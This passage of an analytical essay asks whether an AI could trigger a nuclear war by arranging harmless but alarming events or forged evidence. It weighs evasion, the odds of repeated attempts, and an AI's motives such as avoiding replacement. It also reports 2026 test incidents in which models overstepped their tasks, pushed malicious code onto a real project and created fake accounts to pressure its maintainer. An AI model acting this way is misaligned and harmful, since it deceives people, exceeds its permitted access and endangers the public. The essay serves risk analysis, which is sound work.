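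Sensors would confirm a real event, as the second premise holds, but they would also keep measuring it. For both the Norwegian rocket and Maultsby's U-2, longer tracking was evidence against an attack. Unlike a forged radar track, which the forger can make end anywhere, a harmless object keeps behaving like one for as long as anyone watches it. A second sensor may even help officers recognise the object sooner.

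History supports the third premise, since none of the people who caused these events wanted to provoke a war. Their innocence also helped to end the alarms, because innocent people announce their plans and answer questions afterwards, as Norway did in 1995. An AI that wanted an event to stay mysterious would have to stop the people involved from doing this, and they might wonder why. But even an innocent explanation may arrive too late. Neither Norway's letter beforehand nor its explanation afterwards seems to have reached the radar crews in time.

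The argument's best evidence supports its fourth premise. The loss of one British aircraft at Suez looked like Soviet intervention, and in 1962 nuclear-armed fighters took off because one pilot got lost. Neither event would have meant much in a quiet month. Similarly, in the earlier worked example, the same four reports implied a far higher probability of attack in a crisis than in a calm period.

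If the crisis matters this much, though, the event matters less. An AI that arranged a harmless event would still need a crisis, which someone else would normally have to cause. Many harmless events also happen during crises without anyone arranging them. Several happened in a single week of the Cuban missile crisis, and one more would have raised the total risk only slightly.

Leaders also became more careful during these crises, but their subordinates did not always do so. An alert can give people far from the capital control over weapons and decisions, which is a better reason to take the fourth premise seriously than anything a president did.

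### Why an attempt would probably fail

Someone who arranged such an event would need it to stay unexplained for longer than the other side was willing to wait. The doubt did not last that long in any of the historical cases. A state with a large arsenal loses little by waiting to identify a single object, but this is less true of a state with a small arsenal and poor sensors.

A real event also leaves evidence. It has a location, equipment and a budget, and the people who worked on it remember who asked them to. Critics of the theory of catalytic war relied on the same point when they argued that no small state could be sure of keeping its role secret. But an investigation takes time, so it can prevent a war only if leaders have already decided to wait. The fear of being found out deters only those with something to lose, which would include an AI with long-term goals, because its developers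 could shut it down or retrain it.

The result would depend on the judgement of a few people whom the AI could not choose. Petrov dismissed an ambiguous warning, while the officers in 1995 reportedly passed one upwards, and nobody could have predicted either decision with confidence. This unpredictability makes the plan unreliable, but it isn't very reassuring, because an officer could also make the wrong choice.

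Defenders would also learn from failed attempts. The alarms caused by the Moon, the Titan missile and the Norwegian rocket all led to changes in equipment or procedures. But governments do not always learn. Maultsby strayed over Siberia less than two months after Kennedy promised that such a flight would not happen again.

### Repetition and several events at once

One reply to these objections is that an AI could keep trying. It might not get tired or lose interest, and it would need to succeed only once. If each attempt has the same chance p of leading to a war, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

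1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose that p is 1 in 1,000. The chance of success reaches one half when

n = ln 0.5 / ln 0.999 ≈ 693.

That is a very large number of events to arrange in secret. For comparison, American duty officers held 999 conferences about possible threats between 1977 and 1983, and none led to a launch. Ordinary tests, faults and falling debris gave the system more chances to go wrong than the AI in this example would need.

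The 1 in 1,000 figure is invented, and the historical record is not enough to estimate the real risk, because even if each of those 999 detections had carried a 1 in 1,000 risk, the chance of no launch would have been about 37 per cent. The true risk from a harmless event may be far lower than 1 in 1,000 in peacetime and higher in a severe crisis.

The calculation also assumes that nobody learns from the failures. The table shows the results without that assumption, with the AI free to try as often as it likes, starting from the same 1 in 1,000.

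| What happens after a failed attempt | Chance that any attempt ever succeeds |
|---|---|
| Nothing changes | Passes 50% after 693 attempts and keeps rising |
| The chance of success falls by 1% each time | About 10% |
| The chance of success falls by 10% each time | About 1% |
| There is a 1 in 20 risk of exposure each time, and exposure ends the attempts | About 2% |

In the second and third rows, later attempts are so unlikely to succeed that adding more barely changes the total chance of success. The AI could reach even odds only if each failure cut the next attempt's chance of success by less than about 0.14 per cent. In the last row, it would have an even chance of succeeding before being exposed only if exposure were as unlikely as success, at about 1 in 1,000 per attempt. Persistence therefore helps the AI much less than it first appears to, provided that people investigate odd events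 and act on what they find.

Even a 1 per cent total chance of nuclear war would be appalling. The table gives reason to doubt that repetition would make success likely, and equally good reason to investigate the first strange event properly.

The other reply is that several events might happen together, as in the story about Suez. Officers would have some reason to treat separate real events as independent, since no single faulty sensor could produce them all. If one planner had arranged them all, officers would be wrong to do so and would overestimate the chance of an attack.

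But every additional event involves more people who can explain what they were doing, and one good explanation would make officers look again at the rest. Suppose that each of four events has a 90 per cent chance of being innocently explained in time, independently of the others. The chance that all four stay unexplained is then 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. In a real crisis, telephone lines are busy and governments distrust each other, so explanations may well fail together, which would make the true chance higher.

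An AI could also add false messages to a real event to make it look hostile. But this would give up the advantage in the first premise, that nothing had to be forged. Investigators could then expose the plan through the false messages as well as through the event.

### Why an AI would want a nuclear war

Vermeer's team listed four things an AI would need to wipe out humanity: extinction as an objective, control of the physical systems that create the threat, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and the ability to keep operating without human support. An AI could start a war without the last one, but whether it has that ability affects whether it would want to.

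AI systems run in data centres that need electricity, cooling, spare parts and people to repair them. A nuclear war between major powers would destroy or cut off much of this. RAND researchers expected the infrastructure that AI depends on to "almost certainly shut down" once a pandemic had killed enough people, and a large nuclear war would probably have the same effect. Nearly any long-term goal, whether its developers intended it or not, requires the AI or its successors to keep running, so a misaligned AI that understood its situation would usually have a strong reason to prevent a nuclear war.

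An AI might still arrange such an event if a person who wanted a war gave it that goal, which is close to the danger Johnson describes. It might also do so if it expected its developers to replace it soon and so had little to lose. Or it might want a frightening crisis as a distraction, without wanting a war, and misjudge how far the crisis would go. Kahn's small power faced the same difficulty, since it had to hope for a war that would ruin its rivals and leave it standing. An AI's dependence on people may also weaken if robots learn to run power stations and repair computers. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four capabilities on his list, perhaps without meaning to.

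The argument from dependence also assumes that the AI knows its actions are real. An AI that believed it was in a test or a game would have no reason to worry about power stations. This objection was largely theoretical until 2026.

### What the tests of 2026 found

In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was measuring how well several advanced AI models could carry out cyberattacks. It had deliberately given the models access to the open internet and switched off some of their safety filters, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving the research systems. The institute then reviewed 122 test runs of seven models, according to Lagonsin (2026), in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*. It found unsanctioned behaviour by models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading American AI companies.

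In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the test and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the test in simulation to find out why. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly, but the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5. The investigators advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning includes the idea that nothing is real.

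This weakens the argument that an AI would protect the infrastructure it depends on. A model that convinces itself that its victims are simulated could do great damage without meaning to. Its stated belief may also be an excuse rather than an honest mistake, and the experiments do not fully distinguish the two.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which its models got into real organisations' systems. In all four, the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic judged that the models had ignored signs that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to conceal anything. It then scanned about 481 million records of model activity and selected 9.2 million for closer review,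 which found the same four incidents again but no others as serious.

Arranging a misleading physical event would be very different from what the models did in the tests. People had given them a hacking task, and they went too far in carrying it out. None of them set out to start a war or any other disaster. Their targets were computer systems, where an AI can act directly, and the institute noticed the July incident from unusual network traffic. To arrange a physical event, an AI would have to choose the goal itself and keep it hidden while people in organisations planned and approved the event. The fake accounts show that a model will deceive a stranger to get what it wants, but not that it could deceive a whole organisation for months.

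Anthropic has tried to assess whether its models could act in secret on that scale. Its *Risk Report* (2026) claims that they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm unnoticed, but acknowledges that they might be better at this than the company believes. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the report's section on misalignment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Its best guess was that the risk of a catastrophe was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It gave less credit to safeguards and training, and called Anthropic's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

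Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on Anthropic's internal report, and the company had the right to veto publication, although it removed nothing. If they are right about why the risk is low, it will stay low only as long as the models' abilities are limited, and those abilities are growing fast.

The 2026 incidents point more towards carelessness than plotting, which suggests a more ordinary danger for early warning than catalytic war. An AI agent handling the paperwork for a rocket launch might skip a launch notice or invent an approval because that was the quickest way to finish its task. The launch would then surprise people who should have known about it, even though no one, including the AI, intended that.

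### Forged evidence

Someone who wanted to deceive a nuclear power would find it easier to forge evidence than to arrange a real event. Erin Dumbacher makes this case in *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2025). She warns that a deepfake could convince a leader that an enemy's first strike was under way, and that an intelligence system using AI could raise a false alarm about an enemy mobilising its forces. Her examples of real deepfakes are milder. A few weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, a fake video showed President Zelensky telling Ukrainians to lay down their weapons, and a fake in 2023 convinced people that President Putin had announced a full mobilisation.

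Spreading a false story does not require AI. In 2016 a website called AWD News reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with a nuclear attack if it interfered in Syria. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, responded on Twitter by reminding Israel that Pakistan was a nuclear power too. The Israeli defence ministry then said the report was false. Johnson treats the episode as a modern form of the catalytic danger. It shows how easily a false story can reach a minister, but there is no sign that anyone moved a weapon in response.

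More recent fakes have reached heads of state. Singer writes in AI Frontiers that AI-generated material has already misled some of them, including leaders of nuclear powers, and that American and Pakistani leaders have reacted to such images and spread them online. A president can see a fake on a phone before a warning officer has had a chance to check it.

| | Forged video, picture or news story | Forged sensor data | Real harmless event |
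|---|---|---|---|
| What it can show | Anything | Anything the system can display | Only what is really there |
| What it takes | Little money or skill | Access to guarded military systems | Equipment, people and usually official permission |
| What exposes it | A denial, or sensors that show nothing | Comparison with the original sensors | Longer tracking, or an explanation from the organisers |
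| Closest known case | The false story about Israel and Pakistan, 2016 | The simulated attack on NORAD's screens, 1979, which was an accident | The Norwegian rocket, 1995, also an accident |

A real event has one advantage over the other two, because officers who check their radars and satellites will find evidence of it, whereas they would find nothing to support a forged video. That advantage lasts only until they identify the object. A forged video can be remade in an afternoon if it fails, and it can carry a clear hostile message, which a weather rocket cannot. This probably explains why Johnson, RAND and Dumbacher all concentrate on forgery.

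Forgeries and harmless events both mislead people more easily when they already expect an attack. Johnson cites research suggesting that whether people accept a fake depends more on their existing beliefs than on their gullibility, so some can believe even a fake that is easily disproved. A leader who is sure the other side is preparing to strike will find a fake video convincing for the same reason that British officers in 1956 found the idea of Soviet pilots convincing.

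Dumbacher wants governments to keep humans in control of early warning systems until engineers have solved AI's problems with invented facts and false inputs. This would help against software errors, but less against deepfakes, which are made to deceive humans. A leader who has just watched one needs to be able to ask the warning staff whether any sensor has detected an attack, and to hear the answer before deciding anything.
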